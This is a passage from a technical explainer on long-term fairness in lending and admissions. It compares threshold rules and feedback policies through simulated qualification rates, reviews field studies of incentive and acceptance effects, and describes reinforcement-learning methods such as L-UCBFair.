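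De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a fairness intervention should be judged by where the feedback loop settles, so the final gap is the first thing to measure. Speed also matters, because people live through the years before the gap closes. The overall qualification rate helps show whether equality came from levelling down. The bank will also want to know what the rule costs, and applicants how unequally it treats them in the meantime. Some researchers would not accept unequal treatment even temporarily. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* requires its fairness constraints to hold at every step, although it notes that decisions can steer a population towards states in which fairness requires giving up less.

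The comparison below measures the bank's cost by its errors. Lending to an unqualified applicant counts as 1 and refusing a qualified one counts as 1.25, which matches the main setting's cost ratio of 0.8.

### One round under four rules

Raab and Liu simulated a group-blind rule, demographic parity, the group-specific optimum and their own feedback rule from many pairs of starting qualification rates. The table shows one round starting from rates of 55.8% and 30%, with a feedback gain of 0.1.

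| Rule | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | A next round | B next round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 0.031 | 0.031 | 55.8% | 30.0% | 25.8 points |
| Demographic parity | 0.342 | −0.354 | 65.3% | 21.5% | 43.9 points |
| Group-specific optimum | −0.228 | 0.312 | 48.1% | 38.1% | 10.0 points |
| Feedback | −0.021 | 0.092 | 54.2% | 31.6% | 22.6 points |

In this setting, a group's qualification rate rises if its threshold is above 0.031 and falls if its threshold is below that. The group-blind rule puts both communities exactly at 0.031, so neither rate changes. Demographic parity requires the bank to accept 45.5% of each community. The bank must therefore be stricter in A and more lenient in B, which raises A's rate, already the higher of the two, and lowers B's. The group-specific optimum and feedback both lower A's threshold and raise B's, but feedback moves them much less.

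The next table shows how each rule treats equally qualified people in that round, and what its errors cost.

| Rule | Qualified people accepted in A and B | Unqualified people accepted in A and B | Cost of errors per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 83% and 83% | 15% and 15% | 176 |
| Demographic parity | 74% and 91% | 9% and 26% | 216 |
| Group-specific optimum | 89% and 75% | 22% and 9% | 166 |
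| Feedback | 85% and 82% | 16% and 14% | 172 |

The group-blind rule satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equality of opportunity, but violates demographic parity. Enforcing demographic parity violates the other two criteria. The group-specific optimum violates all three, as does feedback while the gap lasts. Qualified people in B are 14 percentage points less likely to get a loan than qualified people in A under the group-specific optimum, but only 3 points less likely under feedback.

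Feedback costs the bank slightly less than the group-blind rule does, because it moves the thresholds part of the way to their most profitable values. In the first round, switching to feedback would therefore lose nothing for a bank that currently uses one threshold for all groups, and a little for a bank that already uses the most profitable threshold for each group.

### Where the rules lead

In this setting, the group-specific optimum closes the gap faster than feedback does. Under the group-specific optimum, the gap falls from 25.8 points to 10.0, 3.8 and then 1.4 over three rounds. Feedback with a gain of 0.1 takes about 20 rounds to bring it below 2 points. Both rules end with 42.9% of each community qualified, so they level down by the same amount.

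The difference in speed comes from the gain. When the groups are fairly close, the most profitable threshold for a group is approximately

φ_g ≈ φ + 0.5 · (s̄ − s_g) / [s̄(1 − s̄)]

This is almost the same as the feedback formula with a gain of 0.5. The matching gain depends on how quickly the odds of being qualified rise with the score. If the bank used feedback with a gain of 0.5, the gap would be 9.1 points after one round. A smaller gain closes the gap more slowly but treats the groups less unequally in each round.

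Once the gap closes, both rules set the same threshold for everyone, and all three fairness criteria hold at once. The bank's errors cost 176 per 1,000 applicants, as they did under the group-blind rule, because the overall qualification rate and the threshold are the same as before.

Under demographic parity, by contrast, the gap grows to 65 points after two rounds and 79 after three. In the long run, about 88% of A and almost nobody in B is qualified, yet the bank accepts about 75% of each community. Raab and Liu identify this as the patronizing equilibrium that Coate and Loury described. The overall qualification rate is about 44%, slightly higher than under the other rules, so it hides the collapse in B's qualification rate. The problem is visible in the cost of errors, which reaches about 477 per 1,000.

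The ranking of the rules depends on the payoffs. In the third setting, where strictness discourages people from qualifying, one round changes the ratio of the two communities' odds from 2.95 to 3.43 under the group-specific optimum, 2.86 under feedback with a gain of −0.1, and 2.44 under demographic parity. Demographic parity, the worst rule in the main setting, is therefore the best here. The group-specific optimum widens the gap because it is always stricter with the less qualified group, however people respond.

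### A group below the tipping point

The group-specific optimum works in the main setting because there is only one stable qualification rate. Separate thresholds remove the link between the groups, so each group moves to that rate independently. If the rate a group reaches depends on where it starts, separate thresholds can leave one group with a much lower rate than the other.

This happens in the second setting that Raab and Liu simulated. The payoffs are U00 = 0.5, U01 = 1.5, U10 = 0.1 and U11 = 1.0, and the bank loses the same amount from either kind of error. This setting has a stable equilibrium with 86.8% of people qualified and an unstable one at 10.2%. Under the group-specific optimum, the qualification rate of any group that starts above 10.2% moves to 86.8%, while the rate of any group that starts below 10.2% falls to zero.

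Suppose that A starts at 60% and B at 5%.

| Rule | B after one round | B after six rounds | A in the long run | B in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 6.4% | 21% | 98.8% | 74.7% |
| Group-specific optimum | 3.9% | below 0.1% | 86.8% | 0% |
| Feedback, gain of 0.1 | 5.4% | 12% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Feedback, gain of 0.2 | 3.7% | below 0.1% | about 90% | 0% |

With only 5% of B qualified, a bank that judges B separately sets a threshold of 1.47. About a third of B's qualified members get a loan, so few people see a reason to copy them. Under a common threshold, A's higher rate leads the bank to set the threshold at 0.365, which is low enough for qualification to spread in both communities. B's qualification rate no longer collapses, although a gap of 24 points remains.

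Feedback can do better than either rule, but only if the gain is small. Qualification spreads fastest at a threshold of about 0.19, so the common threshold is already too strict for B, and feedback makes B's threshold stricter still. B's qualification rate can still rise as long as its threshold stays below 1.09. With a gain of 0.1, B's threshold is 0.94 in the first round. B's rate rises more slowly than under the group-blind rule, but as more people in A qualify, the common threshold falls, which lowers B's threshold too. Both communities eventually reach a qualification rate of 86.8%.

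With a gain of 0.2, B's threshold starts at 1.52 and its qualification rate falls. The lower rate makes the next threshold stricter still, and B never recovers. Raab and Liu's theorem doesn't cover adjustments this large. A bank with a group this far behind would do better to use one threshold until the group had passed the tipping point before turning on the feedback.

From this start, demographic parity at first brings the groups closer together, to rates of 55% and 6%, mainly by making the threshold in A so strict, at about 1.37, that people in A lose their reason to qualify.

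### Unequal groups and scarce loans

Raab and Liu also drew diagrams for groups of unequal size and for a bank that can accept only a limited share of applicants, but published them with almost no analysis. Some of these cases can be worked out from their equations.

Suppose A makes up 90% of the population and the main setting is at equilibrium, with 44.4% of A and 30% of B qualified. The 14.4-point gap becomes 23.2 points after one round of demographic parity, 12.6 after one round of feedback and 5.4 under the group-specific optimum. The three gaps rank in the same order as with equal groups, but nearly all the change is in B's rate. Demographic parity lowers B's rate by 8 points and raises A's by less than 1. In the long run, B's rate again falls almost to zero, while A's settles at about 48%. This could be easy to miss in figures for the whole population, because nine in ten applicants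 come from A, whose rate hardly changes.

A limit on the number of loans can close the gap between the groups' qualification rates. With equally large groups at 55.8% and 30%, the group-blind bank accepts 44% of all applicants. If it could accept only 30%, it would have to raise the common threshold from 0.031 to about 0.66, and qualification rates would start to rise in both groups. The limit would keep the threshold above 0.031 even as the rates rose, so both rates would approach 100% and the gap would disappear. The gap would also disappear under demographic parity, as long as B started above about 22%.

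A 60% limit does not affect the bank at the usual equilibrium. It matters only if more than about 66% of the population is already qualified. Both rates then rise towards 100% instead of falling back to 42.9%.

These results depend heavily on the payoffs for rejected people. In the main setting, a rejected qualified person counts as five times as successful as a rejected unqualified one, so qualifying is worthwhile even for people who are unlikely to get a loan. With a limit of 30% and everybody qualified, the bank would refuse 70% of qualified applicants. People probably would not keep qualifying for so long under those conditions.

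### A fixed rule chosen for its long-run result

A bank could also use a fixed rule, chosen for the population that the rule will eventually produce. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) proposes such a rule, which gives the probability of a loan for each credit score and group. The rule does not respond to the gap, as a feedback rule would, and does not have to meet a fairness criterion in every round, as it would under demographic parity.

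The method relies on a theorem about Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability that a borrower moves to a given credit score depends on their current score, the loan decision and whether they repay. If people can eventually get from any score to any other, and do not move in a regular cycle, each group's scores settle into a long-run distribution that does not depend on the starting one. A computer can therefore search for the loan probabilities whose long-run result best meets the bank's goals, such as the highest profit with nearly equal acceptance rates among people who would repay.

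In Zhang and colleagues' example of two groups with different transition probabilities, the groups' qualification rates settled at 70% and about 35% under the same acceptance rates. If the bank accepted everyone in the second group, but only 64% of qualified and 5% of unqualified people in the first, both rates would settle at 62.5%. Feedback that responds only to the current gap could not quite achieve this, because these groups need different thresholds to stay equal and the feedback rule returns both to the same threshold when the gap is zero. Some of the gap would therefore remain, like the small temperature error left by the heater with a sensor.

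Rateike and colleagues tested their fixed rule on the Federal Reserve's credit-score data, using four score bands and assumed probabilities of moving between them. They compared it with models retrained in every round. The retrained model with the stronger fairness penalty achieved equality by lending to everybody, at a loss. The model without a penalty made the most money but treated the groups very unequally. The fixed rule came close to equal treatment and earned modestly less than the unpenalised model, but the groups' chances of getting a loan differed widely for about the first 20 rounds.

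The target needs to be chosen carefully. When the researchers maximised overall ability to repay and assumed that rejected applicants work to improve their scores, the best rule rejected every white applicant. This rule met the goal because the goal didn't require the bank to lend to people who would repay.

To find a fixed rule, the bank must know how likely people in each group are to repay at each score, and how their scores change after each decision. If either changed while the rule was in use, the rule would lead to a different population from the one the bank planned. The feedback rule needs only the direction and rough strength of the population's response, not these probabilities.

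The bank's past decisions can also distort the estimates. Rateike and colleagues simulated 50,000 people over two rounds and recorded repayment only for those who received loans. Fixed rules based on these data still led to a stable population, but they treated the groups less equally than a rule based on the true probabilities. The result was worst when the past decisions had been biased against one group.

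A fixed rule has practical advantages, which Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) describe in the published version of the paper. They point out that the effect of a decision may take years to appear. For example, students graduate three to six years after admission, and some loans run for 30 years. They also argue that frequent updates damage trust, because people with the same score may get different decisions before and after a change. Both points apply to the feedback rule, which resets its thresholds every round.

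The 2024 version also suggests using subsidies to keep treatment fair while the population is still changing. Because the long-run result does not depend on the starting point, a one-off subsidy that raises some people's scores affects only the path to that result. In the imitation model, by contrast, a one-off programme that helped people in B qualify would permanently narrow the gap.

The Markov chain theorem does not apply to imitation, where a person's chance of changing depends on how many others in the group are qualified. In the main setting, a fixed threshold moves a group's qualification rate to 0% or 100%, unless the threshold is exactly 0.031, which leaves the rate unchanged. The bank could equalize the two groups' qualification rates by keeping everyone's threshold at 0.5 permanently, but it would eventually refuse 31% of a population in which nearly everyone was qualified.

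### The price of closing a gap

Feedback costs the bank so little in the main setting because a stricter threshold in B serves both profit and equality. If loans help people qualify, the bank instead has to be more lenient with B to achieve equality, and may have to make loans on which it expects to lose money. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* examines how much profit a lender gives up in that situation to close a gap in average credit scores.

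If the lender has to close the gap in one round, it can lose close to 100% of its profit. In the paper's example, everybody in group A is certain to repay and everybody in group B has a break-even chance of repaying, so all the profit comes from A. But a loan to someone in A raises their score by a full point, while a loan to someone in B raises it by very little on average. The lender can therefore keep the groups' average scores close only by refusing most of A's members, even though lending to them would benefit both them and the lender.

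The requirement can cost the lender this much even when the two groups are almost identical. If nearly everybody in both groups has a score too low for a loan, the profit comes from a small minority, and a difference between the groups within that minority is enough to cause the loss. The requirement has this effect only if the gap that the lender tolerates is even smaller than that difference.

Over many rounds, the price can fall almost to zero. The lender follows what the paper calls an investment policy, lending to people whose scores it expects to rise, even if it loses money on them at first. Scores have a maximum, so A's borrowers eventually stop improving and B's catch up. The early losses are limited, while profits from reliable borrowers continue, so the losses become negligible by comparison.

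The proof of this result needs strong assumptions. In one version, every borrower must already be very likely to repay, and people with the maximum score must never default. With a maximum score of 100 and a 10-point advantage for A, the chance of default would have to be well below 10%. In the other version, the lender makes several loans to each person before updating their score, which averages out bad luck.

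Even then, the gap may not close completely. The lender never lends to people whose scores it expects to fall, so any difference between the groups that comes from these people remains. The lender gives up little only if the fairness requirement tolerates this difference, so a lender required to achieve exact equality could not rely on this result.

The paper also reports a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit, one that allowed a small gap in each round and one that allowed no gap. But the simulation's stated parameters conflict with the paper's assumption that a loan which is profitable on average also helps the borrower on average. A repaid loan earns the lender as much as a default costs it, so lending is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 50%. A borrower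 gains 2 points by repaying and loses 14 by defaulting, so a loan helps the borrower on average only when that chance is above 87.5%. If the researchers used these values, the lender that maximised immediate profit made many loans that harmed its future customers. Part of the investment policy's higher earnings may then have come from refusing those loans rather than from accepting early losses to help the group that was behind.

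## Measuring the direction of the response

A gain with the wrong sign noticeably widens the gap between groups within a few years. In the main imitation setting, Raab and Liu's rule with a gain of 0.1 narrows the gap between communities A and B from 25.8 points to about 13 in five years. With a gain of −0.1, the bank loosens B's threshold and tightens A's, and after five years the gap is about 46 points, with 66% of A and 20% of B qualified. The overall qualification rate stays at about 43% either way, so a bank that watched only the average would miss the widening gap.

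A real bank has to infer the direction of the response from what people do. Field studies have found responses in both directions, sometimes within the same programme.

### Two effects of a threshold

A threshold can change qualification at two points. Before applying, people decide how much effort to put in, given the standard they expect to face (the incentive effect). After the decision, a loan or a refusal changes what they can do (the acceptance effect). The rational investment model includes only the incentive effect. Zhang and colleagues combine the two effects in their transition probabilities.

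If a bank raises one group's threshold by a small amount δ, the two effects add up to

change in s ≈ (m − f · τ) · δ

Here m is the incentive effect: how much the group's qualification rate rises, per unit of extra strictness, because people prepare for a stricter standard. It is negative if the standard discourages them. The bank newly rejects a share f · δ of the group, where f measures how many members score close to the threshold. The acceptance effect τ is the difference that acceptance makes to those people's later chance of being qualified. In transition probabilities,

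τ = γ · (T11 − T10) + (1 − γ) · (T01 − T00)

where γ is the share of borderline applicants who are qualified.

Suppose that 30% of B is qualified and the threshold is 0.031, as in the main setting. Then f is about 0.24, so raising the threshold by 0.1 turns away 2.4% of the community. If a loan would have raised these people's later chance of being qualified by 10 percentage points, losing those loans lowers B's rate by 0.24 points. But if the stricter standard also prompts one member in 200 to become qualified, B gains 0.5 points, so its rate rises overall. A study that followed only the borderline applicants would correctly find that loans help them, but a bank that relied on that finding alone would wrongly conclude that raising the threshold lowers B's rate.

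### Effort before the decision

Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, isolated the incentive effect in a field experiment. They paid children in grades five to eight according to their relative performance on a mathematics exam, and tracked how much the children studied on a mathematics website. Each contest involved two neighbouring grades, and the younger children served as the disadvantaged group because they had studied a year less of mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned children either to contests in which both grades competed for the same prizes or to contests that reserved a proportional share of the prizes for the younger grade.

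Reserving prizes increased study effort and exam performance among most of the younger children. The strongest of them did worse, but the group's average still rose. The theory behind the experiment, from *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2020), explains both results. Someone who is far behind the competition has little reason to try, which the paper calls the discouragement effect. Reserved prizes give most of the group a realistic chance of winning, but the strongest members no longer face their toughest rivals and can win with less work. For the advantaged group, the theory predicts the opposite changes but does not determine whether the average rises or falls.

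These results fit the rational investment model, in which a standard motivates people most when it is neither out of reach nor easy to meet. They also mean that the same change in a standard can raise effort for some members of a group and lower it for others. The experiment is a limited guide for a bank or a university, because the children competed for money on a single exam and their disadvantage was one year of schooling. Winning a prize also did not improve their later mathematics, so the experiment contains no acceptance effect.

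*Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) studies a 2003 US Supreme Court ruling that restored affirmative action in three states. Nationwide data on the SAT, a college admission test, showed positive effects for both white students and underrepresented minorities. Administrative records from Texas showed that racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. The improvement among minority students came mainly from those in the top half of the test score distribution, where the policy had most increased the reward for doing well at school.

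All these outcomes come before college, so they cannot reflect the effects of college itself. They suggest that easier admission gives students an incentive to prepare more, again as rational investment predicts for people for whom admission had been narrowly out of reach. The gains among white students also suggest that a gap can narrow without levelling down. But the ruling was not an experiment, so the estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else changed these students' relative prospects at the same time. Schools or parents may also have responded to the ruling.

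A randomised trial in Chile found the opposite effect. The PACE programme guarantees places at selective colleges to disadvantaged students who finish in the top 15% of their high school class, and the trial assigned schools to it at random. *College Access When Preparedness Matters* (Tincani, Kosse and Miglino, 2023) compared 6,054 students and found that achievement before college was 0.084 standard deviations lower in the programme schools. The standard error was 0.040, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to a fall of 0.16. If 30% of students met a college's standard and everyone's achievement then fell by 0.084 standard deviations, the qualification rate would fall to about 27%.

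Based on the discouragement effect, one would have expected PACE to increase effort, but effort fell. According to Tincani and colleagues, the students whom PACE targeted scored 1.5 standard deviations below regular college entrants on high school tests, so few of them could have won a regular place without the guarantee. But *Subjective Beliefs and Inclusion Policies*, by Tincani, Kosse and Miglino, documented that the students were too optimistic about their admission credentials. The researchers think that mistaken beliefs about both absolute and relative ability probably caused the fall in effort. For example, a student who wrongly expects to finish near the top of the class may treat the guaranteed place as already won.

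The rational investment model can fit this result if its threshold is the one people believe they face. Borrowers rarely know what score a bank requires, so a bank could calculate the incentive correctly from its actual threshold and still predict the wrong response.

### What acceptance changes afterwards

The cleanest evidence on the acceptance effect in credit comes from *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008), which reports an experiment with a South African lender that made small, expensive loans to the working poor. In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted their rejected first-time applicants into hopeless and borderline cases. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the 787 borderline applicants, and officers were instructed to approve their loans. Officers followed the instruction in only 53% of cases, partly because their pay encouraged caution. The standard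 loan ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%, and the median amount was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

Interviewers surveyed the applicants' households six to twelve months later and reached 80% of them. Applicants whom the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the others. Since only about half of those selected got the loan, the effect on those who did would be roughly twice as large. Everyone had been employed when they applied, and many households in the survey borrowed to pay for transport. Karlan and Zinman therefore suggest that loans helped people get through shocks that would have stopped them getting to work. But in the same survey, the selected applicants were only 2.8 points less likely to report having left a job since applying. The two estimates are statistically compatible, but the larger one may be too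 high.

In credit records, which cover a longer period, the selected applicants were 7.6 percentage points more likely to have a credit score after about a year and 6.7 points more likely after two. Among people with scores, the average did not differ. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loans also changed who had a score, but it still counts against the fear that such loans trap borrowers in debt and ruin their credit.

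In terms of the transition model, this is modest support for the leg-up case among borderline applicants. Karlan and Zinman measured things that make repayment more likely, not whether people became better able to repay. About 71.5% of the extra borrowers repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those the lender would normally have accepted. If γ is about 0.7, τ depends mostly on what a loan does for people who can repay it. A bank that loosened its threshold much further would reach more people who can't repay, and the average effect could be quite different.

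The experiment contains no incentive effect, because applicants did not know the computer had intervened and nobody in the area had reason to think the lender had relaxed its standards. It therefore does not show whether easy approval weakens people's reason to build good credit, the effect that drives the result in Raab and Liu's main setting.

Researchers in Chile could also follow students past the admission decision. Tincani (2026) reports on 9,006 students and finds that PACE raised enrolment in selective colleges by 3.0 percentage points in the first year and 1.5 in the fifth. These increases were 35% and 30% of enrolment in the comparison schools, which implies that enrolment there also fell, from about 9% to 5%. Half of the extra enrolment therefore lasted to the fifth year, only slightly less than the nearly 60% of ordinary enrolment that did.

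*How Far Can Inclusion Go?* (Carlana, Miglino and Tincani, 2024) examines later labour-market outcomes. The average targeted student benefited, and women benefited most, because students attended more selective colleges. The programme therefore improved students' later prospects even though it had slightly reduced their preparation at school. An operator would conclude that easier acceptance lowers qualification if they defined it by test scores on arrival, but raises it if they defined it by later success at work.

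### Randomising the threshold

Most lenders could use Karlan and Zinman's design. The bank picks a narrow band of scores around its threshold and accepts some of the applicants in it at random, without announcing that it is doing so. Comparing the later outcomes of accepted and rejected applicants gives τ for people in that band. The bank must make this comparison separately for each group because the sign of τ may differ between groups. It also gets repayment records for people it would normally have rejected, which improves its measurement of the qualification gap. To find out whether the rejected applicants could repay a later loan, the bank would have to do more, such as offer a random sample of them a loan the following year.

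To include the incentive effect, the bank has to announce the threshold change before people decide how much effort to make. It also has to vary the threshold between places rather than between individuals. If people copy their neighbours, an accepted applicant and a rejected one on the same street see the same examples, so comparing the two would not measure the effect of copying. The bank could instead announce a slightly stricter threshold in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and compare qualification rates there with those elsewhere. This gives the total response, m − f · τ, which the feedback rule requires.

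Timing can separate the two effects. The Chilean study measured achievement before anyone in the sample had taken up a college place, so only expectations could explain the difference between schools. A bank could do the same by announcing a threshold well in advance and measuring savings or payment records before it makes the first decision.

Experiments that compare places need many people. In the main imitation setting, raising B's threshold by 0.1 raises its qualification rate by about 2.6 points in the first year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need outcomes for about 4,900 people at each threshold if they all responded independently. But neighbours tend to resemble one another. With 100 people per neighbourhood and 2% of the variation in qualification lying between neighbourhoods, the bank would need roughly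 three times as many people, or about 145 neighbourhoods, at each threshold. A bigger change in the threshold would be easier to detect, but it would expose more people to a policy that may harm them, and the response could reverse somewhere between the two thresholds.

### Comparing applicants around a cut-off

A bank that already uses a score threshold can estimate the effect of its decisions without an experiment. Applicants who score just above the threshold are much like those who score just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the decision. The comparison fails if applicants or staff can manipulate scores to cross the threshold. It also gets less precise when officers can overrule the score, as they could at the South African lender.

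This comparison again identifies τ, and only at the cut-off. People on both sides faced the same standard while they were preparing, so the comparison cannot measure an incentive effect. It also leaves out any effect on the rest of the group, most of whom are far from the cut-off but may still copy those who succeed or give up when they see others refused.

PACE shows that estimates of the effect of acceptance can differ widely even within one programme. Carlana and colleagues used both the random assignment of schools and the cutoff at the top 15% of the class. Using random assignment, they found better labour-market results across all targeted students. Using the cutoff, they found that students who only just earned the guarantee were more likely to drop out. Both estimates are valid, but a university deciding whether to keep the programme needs the first, while one considering a slightly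 looser rule should pay attention to the second, because it would be adding students near the cutoff.

A bank using a feedback rule moves its thresholds every year, so it can estimate the acceptance effect at a different score each year. Over time, it can see whether the effect weakens or changes sign at lower scores. This assumes that people with a given score respond in the same way from year to year.

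### Using staggered policy changes

When a bank introduces a new threshold region by region, it can compare the change in qualification rates in the first regions with the change in regions that are still waiting. The difference includes the effects of incentives, acceptance and copying, if people have had time to respond and the regions would otherwise have followed similar trends. Regions that changed early are a poor comparison for those that change later, because their own response may still be under way. In bad cases, using them can reverse the sign of the estimate.

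The American states that banned affirmative action did so in different years, so their bans are well suited to such comparisons. In 2024 the trade publication Higher Ed Dive reported on a working paper that used census data from the first four states to ban race-conscious admissions (Washington, Texas, Florida and California) and found that the bans worsened racial and ethnic inequality. This kind of result is evidence about the total effect of stricter admission, but it cannot separate students who prepared less from students who prepared just as well and had fewer places open to them.

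The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling extended state bans on race-conscious admissions to the whole country. FutureEd's *Affirmative Action Ban Reduces Minority Student Enrollment at Top Universities* summarises a College Board study of more than 12 million students, which found that high-achieving minority students became less likely to enrol at highly selective colleges. The students in the study graduated from high school between 2021 and 2024, so even the last of them had nearly finished school when the court ruled. Data on later cohorts are needed to tell whether younger pupils now work more or less because of the ruling. The nine states that had already barred race-conscious admissions could serve as a comparison group, because the ruling changed little there.

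### From the estimates to a policy

It is useful to estimate the size of the response as well as its sign, because changing the thresholds may not be enough to close the gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the leg-up and lack-of-motivation cases, a group's transition probabilities limit the qualification rates at which any threshold policy can hold it. The limits are the rates that result from accepting everybody and from rejecting everybody. In their earlier example of two groups with different probabilities, the first group can settle anywhere from 44% to 83%, and the second anywhere from 17% to 62.5%. The bank could therefore equalise them at any rate between 44% and 62.5%. If the ranges did not overlap, no choice of thresholds would make the groups equal, and the bank or somebody else would have to change the probabilities directly, for example by helping rejected applicants to qualify.

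The field evidence is weakest on the questions that matter most for the feedback rule. None of these studies concerns hiring, the setting in which Coate and Loury warned that lenient standards could lower workers' investment. In credit, Karlan and Zinman's experiment covers acceptance but not incentives, and only for four-month loans in one country. The admissions studies cover incentives better, but they disagree about the sign of the effect. They also don't test imitation, because none compares groups that face the same standard but have different numbers of qualified people to copy. A bank that sets its gain from the imitation model is therefore relying on a mechanism that none of this evidence confirms, and it would need its own neighbourhood experiment to find out whether the sign is right for its applicants.

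## Learning a rule when the response is unknown

A bank could learn how people respond from its ordinary decisions, without running a separate experiment, and adjust its rule as results come in. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for this kind of problem. A program tries actions, records what follows and shifts towards the actions that lead to the best total result over time.

### Lending as a reinforcement learning problem

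Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), argue that even a decision-maker with a good model of behaviour rarely knows the payoffs in it. They therefore leave the response model unspecified. The state is the population's joint distribution of scores, qualifications and group membership. The action is the classifier the bank uses in a given round, which in their experiments is a pair of thresholds, one for each group. The population then moves to a new state according to a fixed rule that the bank doesn't know.

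Each round produces a loss L and a disparity D, both between 0 and 1. The bank looks for the policy that solves

minimise L₁ + L₂ + … + L_H, subject to D₁ + D₂ + … + D_H ≤ limit

where H is the number of rounds. For two groups, the disparity is

D = ½ · (rate in A − rate in B)²

The rate can be the acceptance rate, the acceptance rate among qualified people, or the qualification rate. For example, a gap of 25.8 points gives a disparity of 0.033.

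A limit on the total is looser than a limit on each round. Over 20 years, a constant gap of 14 points uses up a limit of 0.2, and so does a gap of 28 points for five years followed by no gap. A policy can therefore allow a large disparity early on if that leads to a smaller one later. The long horizon also lets the bank target the qualification gap. A bank that looks only at the current round can't, because this year's thresholds don't affect this year's qualification rates.

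In the main imitation setting, a far-sighted policy could lower the bank's total loss. Suppose the bank's yearly loss is 1, minus the share of applicants it correctly accepts, minus 0.8 times the share it correctly rejects. When 55.8% of community A and 30% of community B are qualified, the group-blind bank loses about 0.255 a year. If it holds a common threshold of 0.5 for five years, as in the earlier example, its yearly loss climbs from 0.277 to 0.302 while most people in both communities become qualified. It can then hold the threshold at 0.031 instead of returning to the group-blind rule. This keeps both qualification rates where they are, and the bank loses only 0.177 a year. By the eighth year, its total loss is lower than if it had never changed its rule.

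### How L-UCBFair learns

Yin and colleagues' first algorithm, L-UCBFair, learns over K episodes of H rounds each. Before every episode, it estimates the total reward (1 − L) and total fairness (1 − D) that will accumulate by the end of the episode for a given state and pair of thresholds. It models each total as a weighted sum of d features of the state and thresholds, and fits the weights to data from earlier episodes, working backwards from the last round.

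The algorithm then adds an exploration bonus to each estimate:

bonus = β · √(fᵀ Λ⁻¹ f)

Here f is the list of features, Λ is a matrix that summarises the combinations tried so far, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is large for unfamiliar combinations and shrinks as evidence accumulates, so untested thresholds look promising until there is evidence against them.

Thresholds can take any value in a range, so the algorithm can't evaluate every pair. It divides the possible pairs into regions and evaluates one representative pair in each. It then picks a region at random, favouring those with better estimates, and draws a pair of thresholds from anywhere inside it.

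A region's score is its estimated reward plus ν times its estimated fairness. The number ν acts as a price on disparity, and the algorithm updates it after every episode:

next ν = ν + η · (required fairness − estimated fairness)

The step size η sets how quickly the penalty weight ν changes, and the algorithm keeps ν between zero and a ceiling. If fairness falls short, the algorithm penalizes disparity more heavily in the next episode. This is also feedback, but it adjusts the penalty weight, whereas Raab and Liu's hand-derived rule adjusts the thresholds directly.

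Yin and colleagues bound both regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the limit, and distortion, the total shortfall in fairness. With high probability, both grow no faster than H²√(d³K), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The guarantee covers only totals, so a surplus of fairness in one episode can make up for a shortfall in another.

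The proof assumes that the reward, the fairness and the probabilities of the population's next state are all linear in the d features. In the experiments, the researchers collected 100,000 samples with a random policy and used them to train a neural network that produced 64 features. They trained the network to predict reward and fairness, but only assumed that the next-state probabilities were linear in the same features.

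The bound is also very loose at this scale. With 64 features and 100 rounds per episode, its main term is about 5.1 million times √K, while the largest possible regret is 100 times K. Even if we set the unspecified constant to one and leave out the logarithmic factor, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 2.6 billion episodes have passed. It shows that learning is possible in principle, but a bank could not use it to give applicants any guarantee.

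The second algorithm, R-TD3, drops the guarantee and the linearity assumption. It applies TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method based on neural networks, to a weighted sum of loss and disparity. The weight on disparity in round t of an H-round episode is t/H. In a 150-round episode, disparity counts for less than 1% of the objective at first, half of it in round 75 and all of it in the last round. The policy can therefore allow disparity early on, which may help it reach a better state.

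### What the learned policies did

Yin and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated populations that follow the imitation model, with payoffs ranked as in the main setting. One population was synthetic and had the same bell-curve scores as the main setting. The other used the Adult dataset of income records, with men and women as the groups and an income above $50,000 as the qualification. In each round, the researchers reweighted these records to match the simulated qualification rates and fitted a new model to produce the scores.

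They compared the algorithms with four policies that look only at the current round. The first minimises average loss and the second minimises the loss of the worse-off group. The other two are versions of these that give disparity half the weight.

In most experiments, the reward was the share of applicants who were both qualified and accepted, with no penalty for accepting unqualified people. A short-sighted bank with this goal accepts nearly everybody, which removes the reason to qualify. In the main setting, such a bank's reward would be 43% in the first year, 13% in the second and 3% in the third. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward would be 30%, 39% and 48%.

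In simulations with a synthetic population, the short-sighted policies left few people qualified in either group, whether the disparity measure was demographic parity, equality of opportunity or equalized odds. The learned policies gave up some immediate reward, up to about 0.1 per round in one comparison, but brought both groups to high qualification rates. In the Adult population, the short-sighted policies drove the two groups' qualification rates apart, and the one with a demographic parity penalty increasingly violated parity over time. The learned policies raised both groups' rates and had lower average losses than the short-sighted policies over 150 rounds from the same 16 starting states.

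Yin and colleagues plot these results, so the values are approximate. While L-UCBFair was learning on the synthetic population with demographic parity, its average loss stayed between about 0.5 and 0.6, and its average disparity between about 0.12 and 0.2. On the Adult data, loss stayed between about 0.3 and 0.37, and disparity between about 0.015 and 0.04. A disparity of 0.12 corresponds to acceptance rates 49 percentage points apart. The short-sighted policy with a penalty never exceeded about 0.002 on the synthetic population, or 6 points, because it accepted nearly everyone, which satisfies demographic parity. L-UCBFair's figures include its exploratory rounds, but they suggest that reaching the better equilibrium involved very unequal treatment.

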